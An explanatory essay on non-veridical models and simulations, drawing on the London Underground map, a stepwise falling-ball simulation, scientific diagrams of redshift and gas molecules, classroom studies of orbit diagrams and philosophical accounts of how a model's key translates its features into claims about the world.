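# Non-veridical simulations: telling what a model gets right from what it gets wrong

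## What a non-veridical simulation is

A non-veridical simulation is a model that differs from what it represents in ways that could mislead someone who draws conclusions from it. Many such models are useful, and people rely on them in classrooms, engineering and daily life. But the model produces true and false conclusions in the same way, and nothing in its output shows which are true.

The map of the London Underground is a familiar example. Designers of such maps leave out everything on the surface except a few landmarks, straighten the lines into horizontals, verticals and 45-degree diagonals, enlarge the crowded centre and compress the suburbs, as Roberts and Rose (2017) describe in *Map-Induced Journey-Planning Biases for a Simple Network*. These changes help passengers. A map drawn to scale would be hard to read and awkward to carry, as Guo (2010) points out in *Mind the Map!*, and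 a passenger in a tunnel may not care which street is overhead. The map correctly shows which line to take and where to change.

The Tube map is often wrong about how far apart two stations are. The entrances of Queensway and Bayswater stations are about 100 metres apart, but the map exaggerates the gap, and Roberts and Rose report that around four journeys a day go from one to the other by train, with a change at Notting Hill Gate. The map also shows two routes from Paddington to Bond Street as roughly equal in length, but one takes up to 15% longer, and about 30% of journeys use it. Guo analysed Underground trips from 1998 to 2005 and found that passengers often trusted the map over their own travel experience, even when they knew the system very well. Transit maps also seem to distort people's picture of the city. *Do you believe in transit schematic maps?* reports that inhabitants of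 the London, Paris and Berlin regions drew sketch maps that matched the transit map better than the geography. The same work suggests, however, that this mixture of prior knowledge and visual bias could call Guo's results into question.

Some parts of the map match the real geography, and others are out of place to make room for a long station name. A newcomer can't tell in advance which parts are which, as Roberts and Rose observe, so a warning that the map is inaccurate would not help much.

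The *target* of a model is the situation it represents, which may be real, like the London Underground, or mathematical, like a triangle. A model is *veridical* if it matches its target in every respect that a reader could take for a fact about the target, and *non-veridical* otherwise. The definition depends on the reader because every model differs from its target in some way. Nobody infers from the Tube map that the Central line's tunnels are red, but people do infer distances from it. A *literal reading* takes every feature of the model to be a feature of the target. An *artifact* is a conclusion that holds in the model only because of how someone made the model, such as the conclusion that Bayswater is too far from Queensway to walk.

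A non-veridical model is still a model of its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) requires any theory of representation to allow for inaccurate representations, and it rejects the idea that a representation must be a copy or mirror image. For example, J. J. Thomson's model of the atom was wrong, but it still represented atoms.

### How a simulation runs

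In its core sense, a *simulation* works out what a system does by taking a stand-in for it through successive states. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus describe the basic procedure in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*. The program starts from a *state*, a full description of the system at one moment, and chooses a *time step*, Δ. It then repeatedly applies an *update rule*, which comes from the physical laws of the domain, to compute the state Δ later, and adds each new time and state to a list. The program stops when a *stopping condition* holds, and the finished list is its prediction.

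The description of the state has to be full only at the chosen level of detail. For Davis and Marcus's example, a ball falling to the ground, two numbers are enough: the height of the ball and its velocity, both measured upward, so that a falling ball has a negative velocity. The update rule has two lines, in which g is the acceleration due to gravity:

new height = height + Δ × velocity

new velocity = velocity − Δ × g

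The run stops when the height is zero or less. If the ball starts at rest 2 metres up, Δ is 0.2 seconds, and g is rounded to 10 metres per second squared, the first pass gives a height of 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 2 metres and a velocity of 0 − 0.2 × 10 = −2 metres per second. The second pass gives a height of 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.6 and a velocity of −4. The third gives a height of 1.6 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.8 and a velocity of −6. The fourth gives a height of −0.4, so the program stops.

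This problem is simple enough for calculus to solve exactly. Until the ball lands, its height after t seconds is 2 − 5t² and its velocity is −10t, which allows a comparison:

| Time (s) | Simulated velocity (m/s) | Exact velocity (m/s) | Simulated height (m) | Exact height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | −2 | −2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | −4 | −4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | −6 | −6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
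| 0.8 | −8 | landed at 0.63 s | −0.4 | landed at 0.63 s |

The simulated velocities are exactly right while the ball is in the air, but the simulated heights are wrong from the first step. At 0.2 seconds the simulated ball is moving at 2 metres per second but has not yet gone anywhere, and at the end it is 40 centimetres under the floor. The heights are wrong because the first line of the rule uses the velocity at the start of each step for the whole step. A real falling ball speeds up during the step, so the simulated one lags behind. After t seconds it is too high by g × t × Δ / 2, which comes to 0.6 metres at 0.6 seconds. Halving the step halves the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) points out that, strictly speaking, a program that steps through continuous equations only approximates their solution.

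Both columns of output look equally precise, and nothing in them shows which one is exact. We learn that by comparing them with the exact solution, which was not part of the run. Davis and Marcus remark that deciding which parts of a simulation are valid and which are artifacts can be much harder than running it. Even in this example, checking the output requires calculus, while the run needs only a handful of multiplications.

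Smaller steps would bring the heights as close to 2 − 5t² as we like, but the result could still be wrong about an actual ball, because the rule has no term for the air. Leaving out the air is an *idealization*, a deliberately false simplification that makes a problem easier to handle or understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents as standard examples. An idealized model isn't necessarily worse. Davis and Marcus compare two ways to simulate a pendulum. An off-the-shelf physics engine, like those used in video games, might treat the bob as a solid shape and the string as a limit on how far the bob can get from the pivot. A first-year physics student would probably treat the bob as a point that can only move along a circle. The student's version is easier to run and quite possibly more accurate. But the student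 has to know beforehand that the string stays taut, and can't learn this from the simulation because the circle is built in.

### One problem for very different models

A sheet of paper with coloured lines on it and a program that drops a ball are very different objects, but they belong together because people use both as aids to reasoning. Barwise and Shimojima (1995), in *代替推論* (Japanese for "surrogate reasoning"), define *surrogate reasoning* as reasoning in which operations on external aids take over part of the task. These aids include sentences, diagrams, physical models, mathematical models and computers. They hold that each kind of aid has its own constraints, and that the way those constraints intervene in the reasoning explains the aid's strengths and weaknesses.

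*Models in Science* divides this sort of reasoning into two stages. A person first learns something about the model, by measuring it, running it or looking at it, and then translates the result into a claim about the target. The second stage can go wrong even when the first is done correctly. A passenger may measure the gap between two stations on the map to the nearest millimetre and still not know how far apart they are in London. Every aid on Barwise and Shimojima's list involves the second stage, so the same error can arise with a wall chart, a wind tunnel or a supercomputer.

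This is a reason to use the word "simulation" broadly enough to include still diagrams and physical models when people inspect them for answers. Usage in the literature varies. *Computer Simulations in Science* quotes a definition of a simulation as a process that imitates another process, and reports the objection that this excludes simulations that mimic a system's structure rather than how it changes.

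A model can differ from its target by distorting, omitting or adding features, and each misleads in a different way. A model distorts a feature when the target has that feature but the model gives it the wrong value, as the Underground map does with distances. The *Models in Science* entry notes that no scale model is faithful in every respect. For example, a wooden car in a wind tunnel has the real car's shape but not its material.

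Philosophers disagree about whether an omission can make a description false. Some discussed in the same entry, including Peter Godfrey-Smith, argue that a description is not false merely because it leaves out a feature. Others allow that leaving out a factor can amount to a falsehood when the factor affects the outcome. The falling ball supports the second view, at least for simulations that run. The update rule has to produce a next velocity, and with no term for air resistance it produces the velocity of a ball in a vacuum, so omitting the air in effect sets its resistance to zero. On a map, the harm depends more on the question the reader is trying to answer. An Underground map without streets won't make anyone think London has none, but a passenger at Queensway might well benefit from seeing the street that leads to Bayswater.

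Addition is easy to overlook because the added feature often comes from the material of the model. A pencil line has thickness, but the geometric line it represents has none. On the London Underground, the Piccadilly and Victoria lines meet at both Green Park and King's Cross. The map that Guo studied showed the connection at Green Park as a single dot and the one at King's Cross as two circles joined by a long link. The link's length doesn't represent any distance that passengers have to walk, but Guo suggests that it may discourage them from changing at King's Cross and send too many of them through Green Park.

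With the falling ball, a modeller can very nearly list the distorted, missing and added features, discard whatever depends on them and keep the rest, because the bad assumption spoils only one of the two columns. The philosopher Collin Rice doubts that this usually works for scientific models. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice accepts that splitting a model into accurate and inaccurate parts is useful where it works, but argues that it rests on assumptions that the best scientific models do not typically meet. On this view, most idealized models are distorted throughout. If that is right, the conclusions people draw from a model need sorting rather than its parts, because there may be no clean set of true parts. The definition of an artifact given above fits either view, since it applies to conclusions.

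It is easy to confuse an error in a model with an error in reading it. Contessa (2007), in *Scientific Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, distinguishes them using the logician's terms "valid" and "sound". An inference from a model to its target is valid if it correctly follows the user's interpretation of the model in terms of the target. It is also sound if its conclusion is true of the target. Suppose the Underground map still shows a station that closed last year. A passenger who reads the map as its designers intended will go to a locked door. The inference was valid but unsound, because the map is wrong. A passenger who takes printed distance for real distance is misreading the map, because its designers didn't intend it to show distance. A corrected edition would not help someone who kept reading it that way.

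The ball shows both faults in one run. The height of 0.8 metres at 0.6 seconds is an error in the model, because the number is meant to be the ball's height and it is wrong. A programmer takes the final −0.4 as a sign that the ball reached the ground at some point in the last step, which is true. Only someone who reads the number literally concludes that the ball is under the floor. Fixing the first fault requires a better update rule, while fixing the second requires a better grasp of the *key*, the rule that translates features of a model into claims about its target.

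### Where the phrase comes from

"Non-veridical simulation" is a section heading in Davis and Marcus (2014), *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, a draft dated 10 December 2014 that went online in June 2015. Davis and Marcus dispute the theory that people understand the physical world mainly by running something like a physics engine in their heads. In this section, they answer a possible defence of that theory, that a simulation can be useful as a cartoon or schema without copying reality exactly. Their main examples are two still pictures, one of light travelling from a star to an observer and one of gas molecules in a piston.

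Davis and Marcus kept the section, with few changes, in a 2021 draft that they wrote with the psychologists Ethan Ludwin-Peery and Todd Gureckis, *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*. A footnote there restricts "simulation" to processes that resemble a physics engine, which fits poorly with a section about still pictures. The section's claim is still that people find unrealistic diagrams just as useful as realistic ones, but that anyone who takes such a diagram literally will draw false conclusions as well as true ones. Telling the two apart often requires reasoning other than simulation.

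## Pictures drawn to a false scale

A standard explanation of why drawings help people reason about physical situations is that they keep neighbouring things next to each other, so the eye can pick out sizes, gaps and crossings that would take work to compute from a written description. Davis and Marcus, who quote a version of this explanation from Chandrasekaran, Glasgow and Narayanan, find it plausible for an architect's scale drawing. The architect can measure any length and will soon notice a mistake in the geometry. But the explanation does not fit their own two examples, the star and the gas piston, which are useful even though most of the lengths in them are wrong.

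### A star, a light wave and an observer

The first example is a drawing by Aleš Tošovský from Wikipedia's article on redshift. The colour of light depends on its wavelength, the distance from one wave crest to the next, and red light has a longer wavelength than blue light. If a star is moving away from an observer, its light waves arrive stretched and the light looks slightly redder, which is called redshift. If the star is approaching, the waves arrive squeezed and the light looks slightly bluer. The drawing shows a star with large green arrows beside it, an observer, and a wavy beam of light between them.

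In the picture, about four wavelengths of red light fit between the star and the observer. The nearest star after the Sun is actually 4.2 light-years away, or about 4 × 10¹⁶ metres, and red light has a wavelength of about 700 nanometres (billionths of a metre), so the real number is about 6 × 10²². Davis and colleagues give 4 × 10²² for the nearest star, which is close enough and would be exact for a wavelength of 1,000 nanometres. The earlier paper by Davis and Marcus gives 4 × 10²⁴ without naming a star. That is about a hundred times too large for the nearest star, but would be about right for one 300 light-years away.

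No sheet of paper could show the star, the waves and the observer at one scale. If each wavelength took up a centimetre, the beam would be about 60,000 light-years long, more than half the width of the Milky Way. Shrinking the whole distance to 20 centimetres would make a star the size of the Sun 7 nanometres across, too small to see.

Davis and colleagues sort the features of the drawing by how meaningful they are. The comparison between the red and blue wavelengths is meaningful, and the drawing is meant to show it. The green arrows are icons, which stand for something but don't depict an actual green object next to the star. The height of the wave is arbitrary, and the artist could have doubled it without changing what a viewer learns.

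Even the meaningful feature, the difference in wavelength, is reliable only up to a point. Red waves are longer than blue ones by a factor of about 1.5. But a reader may take the two waves to be the same light from one star, first receding and then approaching at the same speed. To change the wavelength that much, the star would have to move at about a fifth of the speed of light. Stars near the Sun mostly move at some tens of kilometres per second relative to it, and a speed of 30 kilometres per second changes a wavelength by one part in 10,000. On a wave 5 centimetres long, that is 5 thousandths of a millimetre. A drawing with the correct shift would appear to show none, so this one is useful because it exaggerates the shift.

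### The index card

Davis and Marcus then imagine someone who takes the drawing of the wave literally and concludes that light weaves up and down on its way to the eye, reaching, say, 4 inches above and below the straight line. If this person holds a 3-by-5-inch index card directly in front of the eyes, it should sometimes fail to hide an object straight ahead, because the light can pass over or under it. If the person lowers the card to 4 inches below the line of sight, it should sometimes hide the object, because the light can dip far enough to hit it.

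Both conclusions are absurd, but they follow logically from the drawing if the height of the wave is a position in space. Davis and Marcus point out that nothing in the drawing rules out this reading. The reader has to use *reasoning outside the model*, drawing on knowledge that the model does not contain to decide which of its results to believe.

Either everyday experience or physics would be enough here. Anyone who has held a card in front of their face knows that it hides what is behind it. Anyone who knows the physics knows that the beam is straight and that the height of the wave represents the strength of the light's electric field at each point along it. The drawing therefore shows position from left to right and field strength from top to bottom, but nothing in it marks the difference.

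Knowing the physics helps the reader more than experience does. From experience with cards, a reader can tell that the conclusion is false, but not which feature of the drawing caused the error. Someone who knows what the height represents can also reject conclusions that nobody has tested, such as that a star should be hard to see through a keyhole.

No adult would make the index-card mistake. The knowledge that prevents it is so familiar that people use it without noticing, so they can easily think the drawing contains more information than it does. Davis and Marcus's second example requires knowledge that fewer readers have.

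### Gas in a piston

This picture comes from *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, the textbook based on Richard Feynman's lectures at Caltech. It shows a few gas molecules moving in a cylinder closed by a piston, where a real cylinder would hold about 10²³. It should help a student understand that the molecules push the piston outwards by hitting it. But Davis and colleagues note that molecules in the gas as drawn would hit the walls much more often than they hit one another. The student is not supposed to believe that about a real gas.

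The useful part of the picture leads to an exact formula. Imagine a cubical box of side L and volume V that contains N molecules, each of mass m. One of them is moving towards the right-hand wall at speed vₓ. It bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ. It then crosses the box and returns, a distance of 2L, so it hits that wall vₓ/2L times a second. The force it exerts is the momentum it delivers per second:

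2mvₓ × vₓ/2L = mvₓ²/L

All N molecules together exert a force of Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/L, where the angle brackets mean an average over the molecules. Pressure is force divided by area, and the wall has an area of L². Since L³ is the volume, the pressure is

P = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V

The molecules move equally in all three directions, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩, the average of the square of the full speed. This gives

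P = Nm⟨v²⟩/3V

A litre of ordinary air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules with an average mass of 4.8 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms and a typical speed of 500 metres per second. The formula gives a pressure of 100,000 pascals, which is atmospheric pressure.

This derivation takes the picture literally by assuming that each molecule flies from wall to wall without hitting another. In air, a molecule travels only about 70 nanometres between collisions, a distance called its *mean free path*. (In 1860, James Clerk Maxwell estimated it at 1/447,000 of an inch, or 57 nanometres.) A box 10 centimetres wide is about 1.4 million mean free paths across. A molecule in it hits a wall about 7,000 times a second on average, and hits another molecule nearly 7 billion times. The picture is therefore wrong about which kind of collision is more common, since molecules hit each other about a million times as often as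 they hit the walls.

The pressure comes out right anyway because collisions between molecules conserve momentum. When two identical molecules meet head-on, they swap velocities, and the wall receives the same blow from a different molecule. More generally, the pressure depends on the number and speed of the molecules close to the wall and heading towards it, wherever they came from. Collisions near the wall knock some of these molecules off course, but they knock just as many others onto it as long as the mix of speeds in the gas is steady. Goshen College's *Kinetic theory of gases* makes this assumption, that the number of molecules at each speed does not change over time, and remarks that we needn't know the numbers. Mendoza (1961), in *A sketch for a history of the kinetic theory of gases*, likewise obtains the formula from the single assumption that impacts on the walls produce the pressure.

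The picture's errors matter much more for other questions about the same gas. The table compares a box of molecules that never collide, as the picture shows if taken literally, with a box of still air. Both boxes are 10 centimetres wide, and the figures are rough.

| Question | Molecules that never meet | Real air |
|---|---|---|
| What is the pressure on a wall? | 100,000 pascals | 100,000 pascals |
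| How long does a molecule take to cross the box? | 0.2 milliseconds | 5 minutes |
| How much heat flows from a hot wall to a cold one? | Hundreds of thousands of times too much | Very little |
| How many times higher is the pressure on a piston after it slowly halves the volume, with no heat escaping? | 8 | 2.6 |

The crossing time depends on *diffusion*, the gradual spreading of one substance through another. A molecule that changes direction at random after every step gets only about √n steps from its starting point after n steps. To get 1.4 million steps away, it needs about 2 trillion steps. At nearly 7 billion steps a second, that takes about five minutes. This is why the smell of an open perfume bottle takes so long to cross a room with no draughts, even though its molecules move at hundreds of metres per second.

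The picture gets heat conduction wrong for a similar reason. If molecules never collided, each one leaving the hot wall would carry its energy straight to the cold wall, and the distance between the walls wouldn't affect the heat flow. In air, molecules travel only about 70 nanometres between collisions, passing energy from one to the next, so the heat flow drops as the gap widens.

The last row of the table is more surprising, because it concerns pressure, which the picture seemed to get right. A molecule gains a little speed every time it bounces off an advancing piston. By the time the piston has slowly halved the length of the cylinder, the molecule is moving twice as fast along it, so vₓ² is four times as large. There are also twice as many molecules per unit of volume, so the pressure on the piston is eight times as high. In real air, collisions continually transfer some of this extra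 energy to the molecules' sideways motion and spin, so the pressure is only 2.6 times as high. The derivation above assumed that molecules move equally in all directions, but during a compression this stays true mainly because of collisions, which the picture leaves out.

Leaving out the collisions does no harm if the question is about steady pressure, but it gives wrong answers about diffusion, heat or compression. Nothing in the drawing shows which questions it can be used for. The same drawing would also be correct for a gas at low enough pressure. In a 10-centimetre cylinder pumped out to less than a millionth of atmospheric pressure, the mean free path is longer than the cylinder, and molecules hit the walls more often than they hit one another.

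### What real readers do

The reader with the index card is imaginary, and Davis and Marcus report no experiments on how people interpret their two pictures. Researchers in science education have run such experiments with diagrams of the Earth's orbit.

The Earth has seasons because its axis is tilted, so sunlight strikes each hemisphere more directly at one time of year than at another. Its orbit is nearly a circle. Its distance from the Sun varies by only about 3% and is smallest in early January, during the northern winter. Textbooks usually draw the orbit from a slanted viewpoint, as a long oval. The perspective is correct, but someone who mistakes the drawing for a view from above will think the Earth is much closer to the Sun at some times of year than at others. Many people wrongly believe that summer comes when the Earth is closer to the Sun, and a 2007 report for the US National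 Research Council repeated a suggestion that these drawings are partly responsible.

Lee (2010), in *How different variants of orbit diagrams influence students' explanations of the seasons*, tested this on 652 ninth-grade students at two schools in the Rocky Mountain region of the United States who had not yet reached the seasons in that year's course. The students explained in writing why it is warmer in summer and colder in winter, then broke a seal in the test booklet to see one of six randomly assigned diagrams and answered the same questions again. Every diagram had the Sun in the middle and four Earths, labelled with the first day of each season. The orbit was a circle, an oval, or an oval so flat that two of the Earths overlapped the Sun, and each shape came with or without shading on the dark side of the Earth.

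A coder sorted the answers without knowing which diagram each student had seen. The main categories were distance (the whole Earth is closer to the Sun in summer), side (our side of the Earth faces the Sun in summer and faces away in winter) and tilt. The table shows the percentage of students who gave each explanation after seeing their diagram.

| Orbit | Shading | Distance | Side | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
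| Circle | No | 14 | 26 | 43 |
| Oval | No | 14 | 18 | 59 |
| Flat oval, overlapping | No | 16 | 15 | 54 |
| Circle | Yes | 19 | 31 | 35 |
| Oval | Yes | 14 | 39 | 35 |
| Flat oval, overlapping | Yes | 16 | 27 | 49 |

The ovals did not make students more likely to give the distance explanation. The share of students who gave it fell from 23% before the diagrams to 15% after them, and about two thirds of those who had started with it gave it up, with no significant difference between diagrams. Lee had also seen little sign of the predicted misreading in 24 earlier interviews.

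One reason Lee suggests is that the labels put opposite seasons at equal distances from the Sun. An oval with the Sun at its centre has two near points and two far points, so a student who took it literally and thought distance caused the seasons would have to expect two warm seasons a year, and everyone knows there is only one. These students may have used ordinary knowledge to reject a conclusion the drawing allowed, as the index-card example calls for.

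The shading misled some students. Before seeing a diagram, about 16% of students in both the shaded and unshaded groups gave the side explanation. Afterwards, 20% of those who saw an unshaded diagram gave it, compared with 32% of those who saw a shaded one. The effect was largest for the ordinary oval and was not significant for the circle. The shading is one of the more accurate features of these diagrams, since half of the Earth is dark at any moment, but this explains day and night rather than the seasons. Someone checking the diagram for false features would have flagged the oval but not the shading.

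Lee's result does not quite show that drawing the orbit as an oval is harmless. Galano, Colantonio and colleagues (2018), in *Developing the use of visual representations to explain basic astronomy phenomena*, point out that only the diagrams with oval orbits showed the Earth's tilted axis. Seeing the tilted axis may have led students to choose the tilt explanation and masked the oval's tendency to suggest the distance explanation. Lee also did not test a diagram with the Sun off to one side, which would suit the distance explanation better.

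The categories raise another doubt. Lee reports that almost all the tilt explanations were incomplete or wrong, and that they often treated tilt as bringing one part of the Earth closer to the Sun. A false scale could easily encourage this explanation, which still relies on distance. On a page where the Earth is a centimetre wide and the Sun is a few centimetres away, tilting the Earth does bring one hemisphere noticeably closer. The Earth's radius is actually about 6,400 kilometres and the Sun is 150 million kilometres away, so the difference in distance is at most a few thousandths of one percent. Galano and colleagues describe a study of about 100 trainee primary teachers. Its author raised the same concern about another common drawing, in which the Sun's rays look shorter at the equator than at the poles. Lee's experiment could not detect an effect of the false scale, because all six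 diagrams had it.

Diagrams of the Moon have a similar problem. Galano and colleagues report that textbooks often draw the Moon's orbit in the same plane as the Earth's, so readers may confuse a full moon with a lunar eclipse. Taken literally, such a drawing puts the Moon in the Earth's shadow every month. The Moon's orbit is tilted by about 5 degrees, but adding the tilt would not fix the drawing unless the distance were also to scale. The Moon is about 30 Earth diameters away, so the tilt can carry it 2.7 Earth diameters above or below the line from the Sun through the Earth. The Earth's shadow is only about 0.7 Earth diameters wide there, so the full moon usually misses it. In a drawing that puts the Moon 3 Earth diameters away, the same tilt moves it by about a quarter of an Earth diameter at most, and it still passes through the shadow every month.

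Galano and colleagues' own experiment compared three ways of teaching 13- and 14-year-olds about the seasons, the phases of the Moon and eclipses. Some students had text with ordinary textbook images, some had booklets with images designed to avoid known misreadings, and some had text alone. The students with the designed images did best on a questionnaire about all three topics, and they drew the seasons better than those with textbook images. Galano and colleagues also list the oval orbit among the features that most affected students' drawings and explanations, which conflicts with Lee's finding. Lee's evidence on this point is easier to interpret, despite the problem with the axis, because the six diagrams differed in only a few ways. The booklets differed from the textbook material in many ways, and any of those differences could have helped. But Lee measured only what students wrote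 straight after looking at one diagram, and years of seeing such diagrams may have effects that a single look does not.

Another way to help readers is to keep the misleading picture and add a correction to it. In *Integrating Practice-Based Activities and Visual Representations to Foster Students' Understanding*, Galano and Testa (2025) describe a 2017 attempt by Mason and colleagues, who showed students one image with the Earth closer to the Sun in the northern summer, marked NO, and another with it closer in the northern winter, marked YES. Two studies found mixed evidence that this helped. Galano and Testa suspect that the very elongated orbit in the images still misled students despite the labels.

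Their own experiment involved 337 Italian ninth-graders in 12 classes. Half the classes did a practical activity about the seasons. Within each half, classes had specially designed images, textbook images or no images. Before the teaching and about two weeks after it, students explained the seasons in words and drawings and answered a questionnaire. Students with the designed images did significantly better on both tasks than those with textbook images or none, whether or not they had done the activity. Among students with the designed images, those who had not done the activity did about as well as those who had.

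The researchers randomly assigned whole classes rather than individual students, which probably left only two classes for each combination. A few good teachers could therefore account for part of the difference. Still, the experiment and the mixed results for the YES and NO labels suggest that redrawing a misleading picture helps students more than correcting it with a label.

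## The rules that translate a model into claims about the world

A student who understands Feynman's drawing of gas in a piston concludes that collisions between molecules make no difference to the steady pressure, not that real molecules hardly ever collide. To draw this conclusion, the student needs a key, which here is roughly "what the drawing leaves out makes no difference". The philosopher Michael Strevens has proposed a similar rule for idealizations. When a model sets a quantity to zero, scientists can take this to mean that the quantity is irrelevant to the behaviour they are explaining.

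The same key gives a false result for how long a molecule takes to cross the box, so someone has to know when it applies. Philosophers disagree about where such rules come from and whether models need them at all. Much of the argument began as a dispute about whether science has to be true.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Frigg and Nguyen (2019), in *Mirrors without warnings*, present the dispute as a conflict between three plausible claims:

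1. Truth is necessary for acceptance. (Philosophers call this view *veritism*.)
2. We have to take the claims of science literally. (This is *literalism*.)
3. Much of what science produces is literally false, and yet acceptable.

Accepting a claim here means being willing to use it as a premise or a basis for action when trying to find something out. The first two claims together imply that anything literally false is unacceptable, which contradicts the third. Astronomers, for example, accept models in which a planet has mass but no size.

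One response is to deny the third claim by treating false models as marginal, or as stopgaps that better science will replace. Frigg and Nguyen reject this, as does the philosopher Catherine Elgin, whose book *True Enough* (2017) prompted their paper. Idealizations are central to current theories and as common in them as in older ones. Even if a future science could do without idealizations, that would not explain why today's models succeed.

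Elgin denies the first claim. She calls an inaccurate representation a *felicitous falsehood* if its inaccuracy does not stop it from serving its purpose, which is above all to help people understand something. The ideal gas law assumes molecules that have no size and do not attract one another. No real gas consists of such molecules, but the law helps people understand real gases. As Nawar (2019) stresses in *Veritism refuted?*, Elgin even holds that replacing a falsehood with something more accurate can leave people understanding less. If physicists restricted the gas law to the conditions in which it nearly holds, it would no longer offer insight into gases in general.

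Elgin holds that scientists can accept a falsehood, such as that molecules have no size, by reasoning with it without believing it. Nawar replies that a defender of truth can say the same, by requiring beliefs to be true and letting scientists use falsehoods as tools. Elgin (2020) answers in *Replies* that such representations have much more value than their usefulness in reaching true beliefs.

Frigg and Nguyen argue that a model can be false when taken literally and still be perfectly accurate once its users properly translate it into claims about the world.

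### Four conditions

Frigg and Nguyen hold that a model represents a target as being a certain way if it meets four conditions:

1. The model *denotes* the target, which means that it stands for it, as a name stands for a person.
2. The model *exemplifies* certain features, F. It has these features and also draws attention to them. A tailor's swatch exemplifies its colour and texture but not its size, although it has a size.
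3. The model comes with a *key* that pairs the features F with features G.
4. The model *imputes* at least one of the features G to the target. In practice, a user claims that the target has that feature.

A literal reading is the special case in which the key leaves every feature unchanged. A model can meet all four conditions and still be wrong, because the fourth requires only that someone makes the claim.

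Frigg and Nguyen's simplest example is a map of the world on which Chicago and London are 40 centimetres apart. The map denotes the world and exemplifies that distance. Its key is a scale of 1 millimetre to 10 miles. A user who understands maps applies this scale instead of taking 40 centimetres as the real distance, and concludes that the cities are about 4,000 miles apart, which is nearly right.

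A reader can also apply a map's key correctly and get a false answer. A flat map of a round Earth cannot have the same scale everywhere. The Mercator projection draws everything at 60 degrees north at twice the scale it uses at the equator. If 1 millimetre stands for 10 miles at the equator, Oslo and St Petersburg are 13.5 centimetres apart on the map, so the distance according to the key is 1,350 miles, while the real distance is about 675 miles.

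Frigg and Nguyen's other everyday example is a car's wing mirror. These mirrors are often convex, which makes cars look smaller and therefore farther away than they would in a flat mirror. Manufacturers often engrave them with the warning "objects in mirror are closer than they appear". Frigg and Nguyen treat the warning as a key because drivers are meant to use it to replace the apparent distance with a shorter one.

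The warning has no figure, but we can calculate one from optics. A car's apparent distance from the mirror is its real distance multiplied by 1 + 2e/R, where e is the distance from the driver's eye to the mirror and R is the mirror's radius of curvature. With a radius of 1.4 metres and an eye 1 metre away, the factor is about 2.4, so a car 20 metres behind the mirror looks nearly 50 metres behind it. The factor depends on where the driver sits, so no single number on the mirror would be right for everyone.

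Most models lack even a vague warning, but Frigg and Nguyen think that the keys exist and that students learn them on the job. Some keys are much harder than a map's scale. For example, engineers who tow a model ship through a tank can't find the real ship's resistance by multiplying the model's resistance by the scale.

### An infinite population

Frigg and Nguyen's hardest test case, which they take from Elgin, is a model in genetics. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, and a gene may come in different versions, called *alleles*. Suppose a gene has two alleles, A and a, and that A makes up a share p of all the copies in a population and a makes up the rest, q. The Hardy–Weinberg model assumes that the population is infinite, that its members mate at random, and that mutation, migration and natural selection play no part. In the next generation, the proportions of animals with each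 combination are then

AA: p², Aa: 2pq, aa: q²

If p is 0.6, these come to 36%, 48% and 16%. All the copies in the first group and half of those in the second are A, so the share of A is again 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6, and it stays at 0.6 in every later generation.

In a real population, chance changes the shares. Some animals happen to leave more offspring than others, and each parent passes on one of its two copies at random. Geneticists call this *genetic drift*. In the simplest model of drift, with N animals in every generation, the share of A after t generations typically differs from p by

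√(pq × (1 − (1 − 1/2N)ᵗ))

With p at 0.6, this gives the following results, in percentage points:

| Population size | Typical difference after 1 generation | Typical difference after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 49 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

Frigg and Nguyen translate "infinite" as "large enough for the effects of genetic drift to be negligible". A biologist who uses this rule claims only that the real proportions will be close to 36, 48 and 16%. That claim is reasonable for a population of 1,000 over one generation, but over a hundred generations the same population drifts about as far as a population of 10 does in one. The biologist therefore needs to know the time span as well as the population size, and to have a theory of drift to judge when its effects are negligible.

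Taking "infinite" literally would make statements about the shares of A and a meaningless, not just false. In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens points out that a population with infinitely many copies of each has no definite share of either. Someone who counted them off alternately would find that half were A, but someone who counted two copies of A for each copy of a would find that two thirds were, without ever running out of either. Strevens's remedy is to start with models of finite populations, keep only their rules for how the shares change, and find what those rules approach as the population grows. The idealized model is this limit, which can be defined without describing an infinite population.

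In *Unlocking Limits* (2020), Nguyen and Frigg use the term *limit key* for a key that relies on the model's features being limits of the target's features. Their book *Scientific Representation* (2022) adds the condition that as the target gets closer to the idealized case, its behaviour must get closer to the model's behaviour in that case.

Genetic drift is an example of this condition failing. Without mutation, migration or selection, every finite population eventually loses one of its two alleles by chance. If one allele starts at a share of 0.6, this takes roughly 2.7N generations on average, so larger populations take longer. The infinite-population model keeps both alleles for ever, which is wrong for any finite population, whether it has ten members or a billion.

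Scientists can rarely check every limit. Nguyen and Frigg's book discusses a model of a car jumping a half-open bridge, and reports a mathematical proof that a little air resistance changes the car's path only a little. But the model also treats the car as a sphere and the road as perfectly flat, and it is unrealistic to prove the same for every such simplification. Scientists rely instead on their background knowledge of forces, and the long success of similar models supports their judgement.

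### What fixes the key

Users can make any model accurate if they choose its key after learning the answer. Someone who learns that Queensway and Bayswater are 100 metres apart could add a rule that the gap between them on the Underground map stands for 100 metres. With enough such rules, the map would be right about every distance in London, but nobody could use it to learn a distance they didn't already know.

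The four conditions do not rule this out. Nguyen and Frigg's book describes the key as "a blank to be filled", and in principle allows any operation that turns some features into others. This is acceptable in an account of what makes something a representation, since a bad model is still a model. But to work out which of a model's results to believe, a reader needs a key that does not depend on already knowing the answer.

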